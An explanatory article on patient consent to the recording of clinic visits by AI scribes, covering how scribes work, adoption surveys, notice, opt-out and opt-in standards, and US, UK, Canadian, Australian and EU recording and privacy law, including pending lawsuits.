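# Informed consent for recording clinic visits that software will analyse

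## What is recorded, what the software does, and what consent means

Informed consent to the recording of a clinic visit is a patient's freely given agreement to be recorded, with an understanding of what the recording is for and where it goes. Asking for this consent has become routine because many clinicians now leave a microphone running while they talk with patients, and software turns the conversation into a draft of the medical note. Audio captured in the background, without anyone dictating, is an ambient recording. The software that drafts the note is an AI scribe, and the vendor is the outside company that supplies the software and usually processes the audio. Most of the law and studies come from the United States, with a smaller body of work from the United Kingdom.

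Clinics buy these tools mainly to save clinicians time. US doctors spend about 2.3 hours on paperwork for every eight hours with patients, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system before and after they began using a scribe. Average time on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment, and the clinicians felt much less distracted while talking with patients.

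### One visit, step by step

In the Pennsylvania pilot, the clinician first asked the patient and anyone else in the room for consent to record, then pressed a record button in the phone app of the clinic's electronic health record. Mara Gordon, a family doctor in Camden, New Jersey, writes in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) that many doctors, including Gordon, use their own phones. Gordon puts the phone on the exam room desk, and now silences it first, after book club messages came in during a recording. Once recording starts, the microphone picks up anyone audible, including any companion (a relative, friend or carer who has come with the patient).

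The app then uploads the conversation to cloud servers, and Gordon's phone keeps no copy. From that point the vendor is responsible for the recording. A contract between the health system and the vendor normally binds the vendor to HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law. In the Oman Observer article, Paul Lukac, chief AI officer at UCLA Health in Los Angeles, warned about doctors who choose an app themselves without such a contract. In that case, only the company's terms of service protect the recording.

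Next, speech recognition software turns the audio into text and works out who said what (speaker diarization). The vendor now has both the audio and a transcript. Mistakes can enter the record at this stage. Gordon reports that scribes are known for confusing "I do" with "I do not", which can reverse the meaning of a statement such as "I do not have chest pain". UK general practitioners (GPs) surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* encountered errors most often in consultations with several people present.

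A large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, rewrites the transcript as a note in the specialty's format, with sections such as the history of the illness, the examination and the plan. In the Pennsylvania pilot, the draft was usually ready less than a minute after the clinician stopped the recording. The model can also write other documents from the same conversation. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, gives letters to patients, referrals and discharge letters as examples. The note leaves out much of the conversation. Penn Medicine, the health system in the Pennsylvania pilot, tells patients in its *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)* that the tool filters out small talk. The small talk is left out of the note but remains in the audio.

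The draft goes into the clinic's record system, where the clinician corrects and signs it, taking responsibility for its content. Checking the draft can take considerable effort. One of Gordon's patients had metastatic cancer and, despite many conversations, did not believe the diagnosis. The scribe's draft recorded as fact that doctors had misdiagnosed him. In the Pennsylvania pilot, one clinician found the history section correct 80% to 85% of the time. Another spent at least as long checking the text as writing a note would have taken.

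The signed note stays in the medical record, while the audio and transcript stay with the vendor until it deletes them. For UCLA Health that happens after 14 days, and Microsoft keeps files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York pilot in which one doctor remembered the product team mentioning storage for up to a year, with staff studying the transcripts to improve the technology. Patients can read the note, but they typically cannot get the audio or transcript, which are fuller records of the visit.

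### What is new compared with older notes

Doctors have long written down what patients tell them, often with help from other people. The table compares an AI scribe with the older methods.

| Method | Word-for-word copy of the conversation | Outside holder | Material available for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten or typed notes | None | None for the conversation itself | The note |
| Dictation | None; any audio contains the clinician's summary only | Sometimes a transcription service or software company | The note and any dictated audio |
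| Human scribe | None, unless a remote scribe's service records the call | Sometimes the scribe's employer | The note, and any recording of the call |
| AI scribe | Yes, of everyone audible, until deletion | Usually the vendor | The note, the transcript and the voices |

Much of the difference between written notes and an ambient recording is when someone decides what to leave out. A doctor taking notes decides while the patient is talking, and doesn't write down an aside about a brother's drinking. With a recording, that decision comes after the visit, and the aside remains in the patient's own voice until someone deletes the file.

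### How common it is

Figures from the start of 2026 suggest that around three in ten US doctors use an AI scribe. Among members surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors that offers its own AI tools, the share using AI for voice-based documentation such as scribes rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 29% in January 2026. Doximity acknowledges that the doctors who answered are not a representative sample. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category is wider than scribes, so it is only a rough check on Doximity's figure.

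Both figures are probably too low by now. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported a newer Doximity survey from November in which more than half of physicians said they use some kind of AI every day, up from 37% across the two earlier rounds.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by Emory University researchers, covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records. In June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient tool or was installing one. Those 1,744 hospitals are about 27% of all US hospitals, not counting any with ambient tools that use other record systems. Three products accounted for more than 80% of the installations, so a few companies receive the recordings from many hospitals.

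British figures are further apart. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs used a scribe and another 23% had tried one and stopped. The August 2025 survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one. Some of the gap may be due to growth in use, and some to which GPs chose to answer an online survey about AI.

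None of these percentages is a share of visits. The GPs whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed used the software in anywhere from 5% to 100% of their consultations. According to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, some of the benefits grow with the proportion of visits that clinicians record. Clinics therefore have their own reason to want patients to consent.

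Besides writing notes, software can use the audio to score how well a clinician communicates or to suggest a diagnosis. Of the 103 patients whom Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 30.1% were comfortable with it supporting diagnosis.

### The elements of informed consent

Lawrence and colleagues name disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation as the core elements of informed consent. All of them presuppose capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time of making it. If a patient confused by a high fever agrees to let a phone record the visit but cannot say a minute later what the phone is doing, that agreement is not consent. The decision then falls to a proxy, a person with the authority to decide for a patient who lacks capacity. Because capacity is specific to the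 decision and the time, the same patient may be able to decide about the recording the next morning.

Disclosure means telling the patient what is relevant to the decision, most importantly that the visit will be audio-recorded and that a company will process the recording. A hurried doctor who asks only whether the patient minds a tool that helps with the notes has not disclosed these facts. Michael Turken, an internist at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a nearly identical example in the Oman Observer article.

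Comprehension is what the patient takes in. It fails when someone hears "AI scribe", pictures a cleverer kind of typing and agrees to that. This is a realistic risk. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a questionnaire given to 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Forty had heard of AI in healthcare, but only six (10.9%) said they understood ambient AI "very well", and 28 chose "not really" or "not at all". The sample was small, and patients rated their own understanding before any clinician had explained anything, so the figures indicate where an explanation has to start but not how well one works.

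A choice is voluntary when the patient could say no without being worse off for it. It is not voluntary when a patient who would rather refuse agrees for fear of annoying the doctor whose help they need. This is the hardest element of consent to check from outside. Doctors in the New York pilot reported that patients told them "Anything to help you, Doc", but a doctor can't tell from those words whether the patient agreed out of goodwill or deference.

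Authorisation is the act of giving permission. Knowing about the recording or not minding it is not enough, so a clinician who mentions the scribe, hears no objection and starts recording has not obtained authorisation. Some clinicians may not even mention the scribe to every patient, since only 63% of the scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care* said they routinely sought consent. A clinic may also choose not to seek authorisation and rely instead on notice (telling people about the recording without asking them) or an opt-out (recording unless someone objects).

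### Four agreements that are easy to confuse

A patient in a recorded visit may be asked to agree to several things, sometimes in one breath or on one form.

Agreement to treatment covers the care itself, such as an examination, a prescription or an operation. Patients often agree to routine care implicitly, as when they hold out an arm for the blood pressure cuff, but this does not show that they agree to be recorded.

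Consent to being recorded is separate from consent to care, and a patient can refuse to be recorded and still get care. Penn Medicine tells its patients that taking part is optional and that the recording can be stopped at any time.

Secondary use means anything done with the recording or transcript beyond writing the note for that visit. The law firm McDermott's *All about AI scribes FAQs for health systems and providers* lists reasons an institution might want to keep the files, including training AI models, training staff and having evidence of aggressive behaviour by a patient. It is hard to see how consent to software help with the notes could cover the last of these.

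The survey by Lawrence and colleagues shows that patients can accept a scribe but object to sharing data with the company that makes it. Of the 103 patients, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using the tool and 61 did not want their data shared with the vendor, so at least 35, about a third of the sample, held both views. Yet a scribe of the usual kind cannot work until the vendor has the audio. Perhaps these patients took "shared" to mean shared for the vendor's own purposes, which would be a reasonable reading, or perhaps nobody had told them how the tool works. The sample was well educated and young, with a mean age of 37, so the survey provides little evidence about older patients.

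Agreement to take part in research is different again, because a study is meant to answer a question and need not benefit the person in it. In New York, clinicians obtained spoken consent to the scribe at the start of each visit. Patients who filled in the researchers' hour-long survey agreed to that separately, through the survey platform, and received $30. In the Pennsylvania pilot, patients agreed to the scribe but did not join a study, since the project team gathered data about the clinicians and never collected or reviewed patient information. If either hospital later wanted to study the recordings, for example to learn how doctors break bad news, those patients would not have agreed to that by agreeing to the scribe.

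## Notice, a right to refuse, or permission

Before a clinic records patients, it has to decide whether to only tell them about the recording, let them refuse it, or wait until they agree to it. People often call all three "consent", but each option protects different patients.

### The three standards

Notice requires the clinician to tell the patient about the recording. A clinician who does so has met the standard, whether or not the patient agrees.

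An opt-out requires the clinician to do without the recording if the patient objects. If the patient does not object, recording goes ahead.

Opt-in consent requires the clinician to inform the patient and then get a yes before recording starts.

Suppose a patient has come about poor sleep and is working up to mentioning how much they drink. The doctor puts a phone on the desk and says, "I'll be using a tool that records us and writes my notes." The patient dislikes the idea but says nothing. The doctor may record under notice, because the patient has been told, and under an opt-out, because the patient has not objected. Under opt-in consent, the doctor has to ask first and may record only if the patient agrees.

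| Standard | If the patient says nothing | If the patient says no |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Recording may go ahead | Recording may still go ahead |
| Opt-out | Recording may go ahead | No recording |
| Opt-in consent | No recording | No recording |

With notice alone, the clinic records every patient. An opt-out excludes only patients who object, whereas opt-in consent also excludes those who say nothing. A patient who doesn't know about the opt-out and assumes that recording is compulsory has no reason to object, so for that patient an opt-out amounts to notice.

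### The argument that notice is enough

Doctors have dictated notes for decades without asking patients, and a common argument for notice starts from there:

1. An AI scribe only updates dictation.
2. Dictation does not need the patient's consent.
3. So an AI scribe does not need the patient's consent either.

Some clinicians see AI scribes only as a way to take notes. One internist interviewed by Lawrence and colleagues thought of the scribe as a tool "just used for documentation". NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes digital dictation as an earlier version of the same technology.

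Dictation and scribes both save typing and produce a note that the clinician signs. But a dictation device records only the clinician's summary, while a scribe also records the patient.

A scribe also does more than dictation software, which types what the doctor said. It chooses what to include and how to phrase it. Another New York internist told Lawrence and colleagues that the scribe worked like dictation but also interpreted the conversation, and that it had given a patient a diagnosis the doctor did not believe the patient had. British regulators have made a similar distinction. Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, a law firm's commentary on an earlier version of the NHS guidance, explains that they treated software that summarises consultations for the patient's record as a medical device and distinguished it from word-for-word transcription. That rule is about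 product safety, so it does not settle what patients must agree to, but it counts against the idea that a scribe is only dictation.

In practice, dictation needs no consent. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, argue that the US legal doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't oblige doctors to tell patients about a scribe at all. The doctrine covers the risks of treatments and procedures. Writing a note is neither, and current scribes play no part in the doctor's treatment decisions. Gerke and Simon think the ethical duty is wider than the legal one. They also point out that wiretap statutes and other laws apply to the recording itself, so a doctor could satisfy the informed consent doctrine and still record illegally.

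Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the reason for not asking patients about dictation also applied to scribes. The likely reason is that patients expect doctors to keep records, and dictation captures only what the doctor would have written anyway. That reason doesn't apply to an audio recording of the patient. Ontario's privacy commissioner seems to agree. According to the law firm BLG (2026), health organisations in Ontario do not normally obtain consent for the technology they use to process health information, but the commissioner has said that AI scribes would generally require it.

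Another problem with the dictation argument is that it would allow clinics to record patients without telling them. Doctors don't announce that they are going to dictate, so if a scribe were only dictation, they wouldn't need to announce the scribe either. Anyone who thinks patients should at least hear about the recording already accepts that it differs from dictation in some way that matters.

Other medical software makes a better comparison. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) presents a framework by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues for deciding what to tell patients. They observe that doctors rarely discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or risk calculators with patients, although these tools affect treatment. A scribe usually affects treatment less, but unlike an electrocardiogram reader, it can store sensitive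 details such as a patient's account of their drinking. Mello and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. This is decent evidence for telling patients, though the question was about notification, not permission.

### The argument for asking first

The case for opt-in consent also rests on several claims:

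1. A scribe records a private conversation and usually passes the recording to a company.
2. Patients should be able to decide whether that happens to their own conversations.
3. A patient's silence does not show what they have decided.
4. Asking does not do more harm than good.
5. So the clinician should get a yes before recording.

The description of the recording is accurate for typical scribes. The argument would be weaker for a product that ran entirely on the clinic's computers and kept no audio, though it would still process the conversation.

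Whether patients should get to decide is more open to dispute. Clinics make many record-keeping choices without consulting patients, and a patient can't insist that a hospital keep no record at all. But a hospital needs a record to treat people safely, and it can make one without audio. Patients also differ in how much they have to lose, in ways a clinician can't see. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients, of whom 65 said a scribe would not change their behaviour at a routine physical examination, while 53 said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing illicit activity. A doctor who decides for everyone will not know which patients are about to raise such a subject.

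The patient with the drinking problem shows why silence is poor evidence of agreement. Gerke and Simon suggest that patients may also worry that a doctor will see them as difficult if they object. Patients who have trouble understanding health information, or who come from a culture that values deference to authority, may find it especially hard to question a doctor. Patients who can't easily change doctors have another reason to keep quiet.

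A patient's agreement can also be poor evidence that they are willing to be recorded. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient, XY, who declines recording on a form because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. At the visit, a medical assistant says that most patients consent. The doctor says they now rely on the technology for their notes and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY hesitates, agrees, and never asks about the drugs.

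This clinic officially uses opt-in consent, but the staff treated recording as the default and left XY to justify a refusal that XY had already given in writing. Requiring patients to agree does not prevent this kind of pressure, but it gives the clinician a chance to notice reluctance, such as XY's hesitation. Under an opt-out policy, the doctor would not have needed to wait for an answer.

The claim that asking does little harm attracts the most practical objections. Asking takes time. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 17 family doctors in the Toronto area described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a demand on the conversation. A formal request for permission might also make patients worry about something they would otherwise have ignored. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*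 summarises a related concern from Mello and colleagues, that telling patients about every AI tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust.

But that warning is about telling patients, so it counts against notice as well as against asking. It is also about disclosing every tool, and few other tools keep a recording of the patient's voice. Some of the suspicion would be reasonable too, because asking is meant to tell patients that a company will hold the audio and to find out whether they mind.

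The objection that asking may make patients suspicious is strongest when the asking is done badly, such as by reading out a long list of risks that the clinician can't explain. Gerke and Simon note that a doctor who can't answer basic questions about the tool may lose the patient's trust for that reason alone. They suggest showing a short video about the scribe's benefits and risks, then having staff available to answer questions. The possibility of suspicion seems to be a better reason to prepare the question than to avoid asking it.

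### US state laws on AI recording

Few US states have laws specifically about AI recording in clinics. In the others, general recording laws still apply. The new laws in Rhode Island and Louisiana require only notice for ordinary medical visits. Legislators and regulators have required consent mainly in mental health care.

Rhode Island's law took effect in June 2026. Its operative section, which the legal blog Data Protection Report quotes in full, is one sentence. Healthcare providers and facilities that use AI to document visits "shall notify patients of the use of AI for that sole purpose" and must check the resulting documentation for accuracy after the visit. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), the bill as introduced in February, required only the notice, and the duty to check was added later.

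The sentence contains no right to refuse. But in the press release *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), Senator Pamela Lauria, a sponsor of the law and a nurse practitioner, said patients would "have the option to opt-out if they are not comfortable". The urgent care journal JUCM then reported that the law requires clinics to provide an opt-out process. Many clinics will probably let patients refuse, but a patient whose clinic does not would have to rely on another law.

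Rhode Island's notice requirement is also limited. Clinics must tell patients about the AI, but the wording does not mention recording or specify when patients must be told. A clinic could arguably comply by saying "We use AI to help write our notes", which a patient could hear without realising that a microphone was on.

Louisiana's law is more specific about the recording, but legislators removed a stronger protection while it was still a bill. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), as Representative Stephanie Berault introduced it, required healthcare professionals to get spoken consent before recording a visit for AI transcription and, if the patient refused, to continue the appointment without transcription. The House Committee on Health and Welfare removed both the consent requirement and the patient's ability to opt out, according to the official digest *HB 475 Engrossed*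 (2026).

The rest became *Act No. 649* (2026), in force since August 1, 2026. A professional must tell the patient aloud about the recording device, software or service before recording starts. Licensing boards may discipline those who don't. The act also protects them from civil liability unless they were grossly negligent or acted wilfully, which makes it hard for a patient to sue over a breach.

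Some descriptions of the new law still use consent language from an earlier version of the bill. The legislature's page for *HB475* (2026) still has a caption about obtaining a patient's consent. Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the law a "consent requirement" in a heading but then correctly describes a duty to disclose. *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*, from the law firm AGG, clearly distinguishes disclosure from consent and advises clinics to plan for patients who object, a situation for which the act gives no instructions.

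Maine requires consent, but only for therapy. The governor signed the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), LD 2082, on April 13, 2026. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) incorrectly lists it as HB 2082. According to the law firm Orrick, a therapist who wants to use AI with recorded or transcribed sessions must give the client written notice of what the AI is for and how it collects and processes data, and then obtain consent.

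The original text of the Maine Legislature's bill, which a committee later amended, defined consent as "a clear, explicit and affirmative act" that expressed the client's written agreement and that the client could take back. Accepting general terms of use did not count if they mixed AI with unrelated matters. Neither silence nor a signature on an ordinary intake form would have met this definition.

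Rhode Island uses both standards. A separate law from June 2026 requires written consent when licensed mental health professionals use AI in recorded or transcribed sessions, as Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. A therapist there therefore needs written consent before using AI to record a patient describing suicidal thoughts, while the state's AI laws require a family doctor only to give notice. Therapy involves more sensitive conversations on average, but many people first raise sensitive subjects with a family doctor.

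On January 1, 2027, Arizona will join the states that require consent in mental health care. Silverboard and colleagues report that behavioural health professionals there will have to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

Texas has two notice laws that cover the use of AI, not recording. As Phelps Dunbar describes them, one requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and the other requires a plain-language notice when AI is used in treatment. An AI scribe that only drafts the note may fall outside both. If it begins to suggest diagnoses, the clinic would need to tell patients about that function.

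### England's implied consent

English guidance relies on what patients can be expected to know rather than on the dictation argument. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff that they do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care. They can rely on implied consent, meaning agreement that a professional may reasonably infer from the situation. For example, a patient referred to hospital expects the GP to send the relevant history, and nobody asks for separate permission.

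Implied consent depends on the patient knowing what is happening. NHS England accepts that most people don't yet expect a scribe, so staff must tell patients about it at the start of every session. If a patient objects, staff cannot use the tool. This amounts to an opt-out with compulsory notice. It gives patients who object more protection than the laws in Rhode Island and Louisiana do, but staff can still record a patient who dislikes the idea and says nothing.

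UK data protection law does not require consent to record a clinic visit for analysis by software. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. NHS England expects health services to rely on their public task and on the provision of care. Patients have a formal right to object under the UK GDPR, but an organisation can override an objection if it has compelling grounds. Patients can also refuse under the common law of confidentiality, and staff must respect that refusal.

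The weak point is how patients find out that they can refuse. NHS England's sample wording for staff includes the line "It's a tool that will record our conversation", and explains what the notes are for and that the clinician will delete the recording after checking them. The wording doesn't mention refusal. For more information, it refers patients to the privacy notice, which should explain how to ask staff not to use a scribe. Patients who hear the sample wording but don't read the privacy notice are therefore told about the recording but not that they can refuse it. Adding a sentence about refusal to the sample wording would fix this.

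When a patient objects, NHS England advises staff to explain how the objection might affect care, for instance by leaving less time to interact or producing less structured notes. The explanation may be true, and patients are entitled to hear it, but someone who has just found the courage to object could easily take it as a reason to back down.

NHS England advises data protection staff, in guidance last edited in June 2026, that patients who already know the technology may eventually not need to be told about it every time. That follows from the logic of implied consent, since people who expect a scribe can be taken to accept it. Not telling them would also remove the moment when a patient who accepted recording at a visit for a sore throat might object to it at a visit about something else.

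### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canadian guidance mostly favours asking patients for consent. BLG reviewed the rules in three Canadian jurisdictions, including Ontario, and concluded that clinicians need consent to use AI scribes in all three. Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes* notes that the January 2026 guidance from the privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia is not binding. Alberta's regulator of doctors, CPSA, requires them to inform patients whenever they use AI, including a scribe, but requires meaningful consent only "where appropriate" (*When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients*, 2026).

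The *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement* from the University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine ends by asking, "Do I have your permission to use the AI scribe for this visit?" It also assures patients that refusing will not affect their care, and it includes sample chart entries for patients who agree, refuse or change their minds partway through. But it never says that the tool records, only that it "may process what we discuss". The script therefore asks for permission more clearly than NHS England's does, but it explains less clearly what the patient is agreeing to.

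Combining the two would not be difficult. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) gives California doctors a short reply for patients who decline: "No problem at all. We'll continue without the recording."

Australia has the clearest opt-in position of these countries. InSight+ (2026), a magazine for doctors, says they need consent before using a scribe, and adds that recording a private conversation without consent is a crime in some states and territories. The medical insurer Avant warns that telling patients "I'm using software to assist with your medical record" may not be enough for informed consent, because it doesn't explain what the scribe collects or does with that information. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) suggests using waiting-room posters and registration forms to tell patients about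 scribes, but also refers clinicians to separate consent requirements, so posters can prepare patients to be asked for consent but don't replace asking.

Opt-in consent can still let a clinic make recording a condition of the appointment. In Australia, a patient declined a scribe, the clinic refused to go ahead, and the patient had to cancel an appointment worth A$1,300, according to MedBound Times' *Can You Say No to Your Doctor Using an AI Scribe?*. The clinic recorded no one without consent, but a patient who needed that appointment would have had little real choice. In *Off the Record*, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch calls for Australia's privacy regulator to issue guidance that includes a right to refuse without losing care. Louisiana's original bill required the appointment to continue without the scribe if a patient refused.

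In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), from which the UK version derives, also allows health services to use patients' data for care without relying on consent, as long as they tell patients about it. When an organisation does rely on consent, it cannot treat silence as agreement. Member states also have their own rules on recording. Germany's criminal code, for example, makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authorisation, so a German doctor has to consider more than data protection law.

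### Recording nurses at Mayo Clinic

Patients at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital network, can reportedly opt out of being recorded, but one patient seems to have had no real chance to do so. *Mayo Clinic's Ambient Nursing Documentation* describes a system that captures conversations between nurses and patients and turns them into entries in the health record. In *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media that Mayo was using the system in emergency rooms and recording patients unless they opted out.

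Cox's source had taken their elderly father to the emergency department. About halfway through the visit, the source got up to stretch their legs and noticed a poster the size of a sheet of printer paper, away from the bed and the visitors' chairs. It said that Mayo "would like to record interactions between you and your nurse" and invited patients to ask staff for more information. The father had not noticed it, and the source did not raise it with anyone because they were in the middle of an emergency.

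This is one anonymous account, supported by a photograph of the poster. Neither Mayo nor Abridge, the company that worked with it on the nursing tool, responded to Cox, so the report does not establish whether nurses usually tell patients about the recording as well. If the account is accurate, the father did not even get notice, because he never received the information the hospital had put on a wall. He could not have opted out because he did not know about the recording.

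The poster's phrase "would like to record" makes this worse because it sounds like a request, although recording did not depend on an answer. A patient who read it could reasonably have expected someone to come and ask.

All three standards are hard to apply in emergency departments. Patients may be in pain, frightened or confused, and several nurses may come and go, so there may be no obvious moment to explain the recording. This may be partly why posters appeal to hospitals. But the same conditions make an opt-out less suitable there than in an ordinary clinic, because it relies on patients to notice the recording, understand it and object. A nurse could at least mention the recording when first seeing the patient. Penn Medicine tells patients that clinicians use its scribe with their consent, which in an emergency room would mean leaving the recorder off until the patient was well enough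 to answer.

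## Recording laws and the lawsuits over recorded visits

Every US clinic that records patients has to follow older laws about recording conversations, regardless of its state's law on AI. Legislators wrote those laws with wiretaps and hidden microphones in mind, but patients now use them to sue health systems over AI scribes. Some of the laws set a fixed sum for each violation, so a patient can claim money without having suffered a financial loss.

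### Whose agreement the law requires

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits people from using a device to intentionally intercept a phone or face-to-face conversation unless one participant has agreed beforehand, a rule known as one-party consent. A doctor who starts a scribe is a participant, so under federal law the doctor's own agreement is normally enough, even if the patient doesn't know about the recording.

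The exception does not apply to a recording made "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a wrong for which one person can sue another, such as a serious invasion of privacy. A doctor who recorded a famous patient to sell the tape would lose the exception. If the doctor only wants a draft note, the purpose is lawful, so a patient suing under the Act has to identify some other crime or tort, perhaps an illegal disclosure of medical information to the vendor.

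Plaintiffs have had some success with federal claims about health data on websites. *Fifth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Adtech Class Action On Narrow Grounds*, by Maatman, Donoho and colleagues, describes an October 23, 2026 ruling that revived a suit against the eyewear seller Eyemart Express over advertising software on its website. The appeals court found that the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts about the disclosure of their health information. Patients suing over scribes can cite the ruling, but a vendor that drafts notes for a clinic has a stronger defence than a company that collects data for advertising.

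State laws can be stricter. In an all-party state, everyone in the conversation, which can include relatives in the exam room, has to agree to the recording. Anderson and colleagues, writing in the journal NEJM AI in 2026, count 34 one-party states and 16 with all-party or mixed rules.

Other counts differ mainly because some states don't fit either group. Oregon allows one participant to record a phone call but requires anyone recording a face-to-face conversation to tell the others. A list written for people who record phone calls would put Oregon among the one-party states, and an Oregon clinic that relied on it could break the law by recording an in-person visit without telling everyone present. Nevada, by contrast, has its stricter rule for phone calls. Michigan's statute appears to require everyone's agreement, but a state appeals court decided in 1982 that participants may record their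 own conversations.

In a telehealth visit, the doctor and patient may be in states with different recording laws. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied California's all-party rule to calls that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia, a one-party state. A clinic with patients in several states would be safest following the strictest rule that might apply.

All-party consent laws also don't always require people to opt in. Washington State's statute treats everyone as having consented if a participant announces the recording and the announcement is itself recorded. In the 2006 case, the California court said that a business could comply by telling callers at the start that it was recording, because anyone who objected could end the call. That reasoning is less convincing in an exam room, because a patient with chest pain can't easily leave, so staying after an announcement is weak evidence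 of agreement.

### California's two laws and HIPAA

California law matters most for the current lawsuits. Section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) prohibits anyone from recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. This applies to participants in the conversation too, so a clinic can violate the law by recording its own visits.

Under the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), a healthcare provider generally needs the patient's written authorisation before giving identifiable medical information to someone else. One of the act's exceptions covers companies that process medical data or do other administrative work for the provider. Health systems will probably argue that a scribe vendor is such a company.

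HIPAA does not require a patient's consent to recording. It lets providers use and share patient information for treatment, payment and running their organisations without asking the patient. If a vendor handles the information, the provider must have a contract that obliges the vendor to protect it. But stricter state laws also apply. A California clinic with a sound HIPAA contract can still violate section 632 by starting a scribe without telling the patient, so HIPAA compliance is not a defence to a claim of secret recording.

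| Law | What it restricts | Whose agreement it requires | What a patient can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting a conversation | One participant's, unless the purpose is criminal or tortious | Up to $10,000 in statutory damages |
| CIPA, section 632 | Recording a confidential conversation | Every participant's | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is more |
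| CMIA | Disclosing or negligently releasing medical information | The patient's, in writing, unless an exception applies | $1,000 for a negligent release, plus any actual loss |
| HIPAA | Using and sharing patient information | None for treatment, payment and operations | Nothing, because patients cannot sue under HIPAA |

### Is the vendor a tool or a third party?

Much of the litigation over software that listens to conversations depends on whether courts treat the vendor as a third party to the conversation or as the supplier of a recording tool. The manufacturer of a pocket recorder takes no part in a visit that a doctor records with it, but a friend whom the doctor secretly allows to listen is a third party. Scribe software resembles the recorder in that the doctor decides when to turn it on, and resembles the friend in that the audio goes to a company with its own staff and commercial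 interests.

The answer matters most under another part of CIPA, section 631, which prohibits outsiders from tapping into a communication. People can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, so a section 631 claim against the vendor usually fails if the vendor is only a tool of the business. Section 632 also applies to participants, so a clinic that recorded a patient without consent could not defend itself under that section by showing that the vendor was only a tool.

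Judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a third party to a conversation. Under the "extension" approach, a vendor that handles the conversation only for its client counts as part of the client. Under the "capability" approach, the vendor is a third party if it could use the data for its own benefit, even if it never does.

The leading examples come from outside medicine. In February 2025, a federal court in northern California applied the capability test to Google in *Ambriz v. Google*, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The court took the test from an earlier case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the same court chose the capability test over the extension approach in a suit about ConverseNow, an AI assistant that takes pizza orders. She let the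 claims under both sections go ahead, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, so neither court found that the company had broken the law. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

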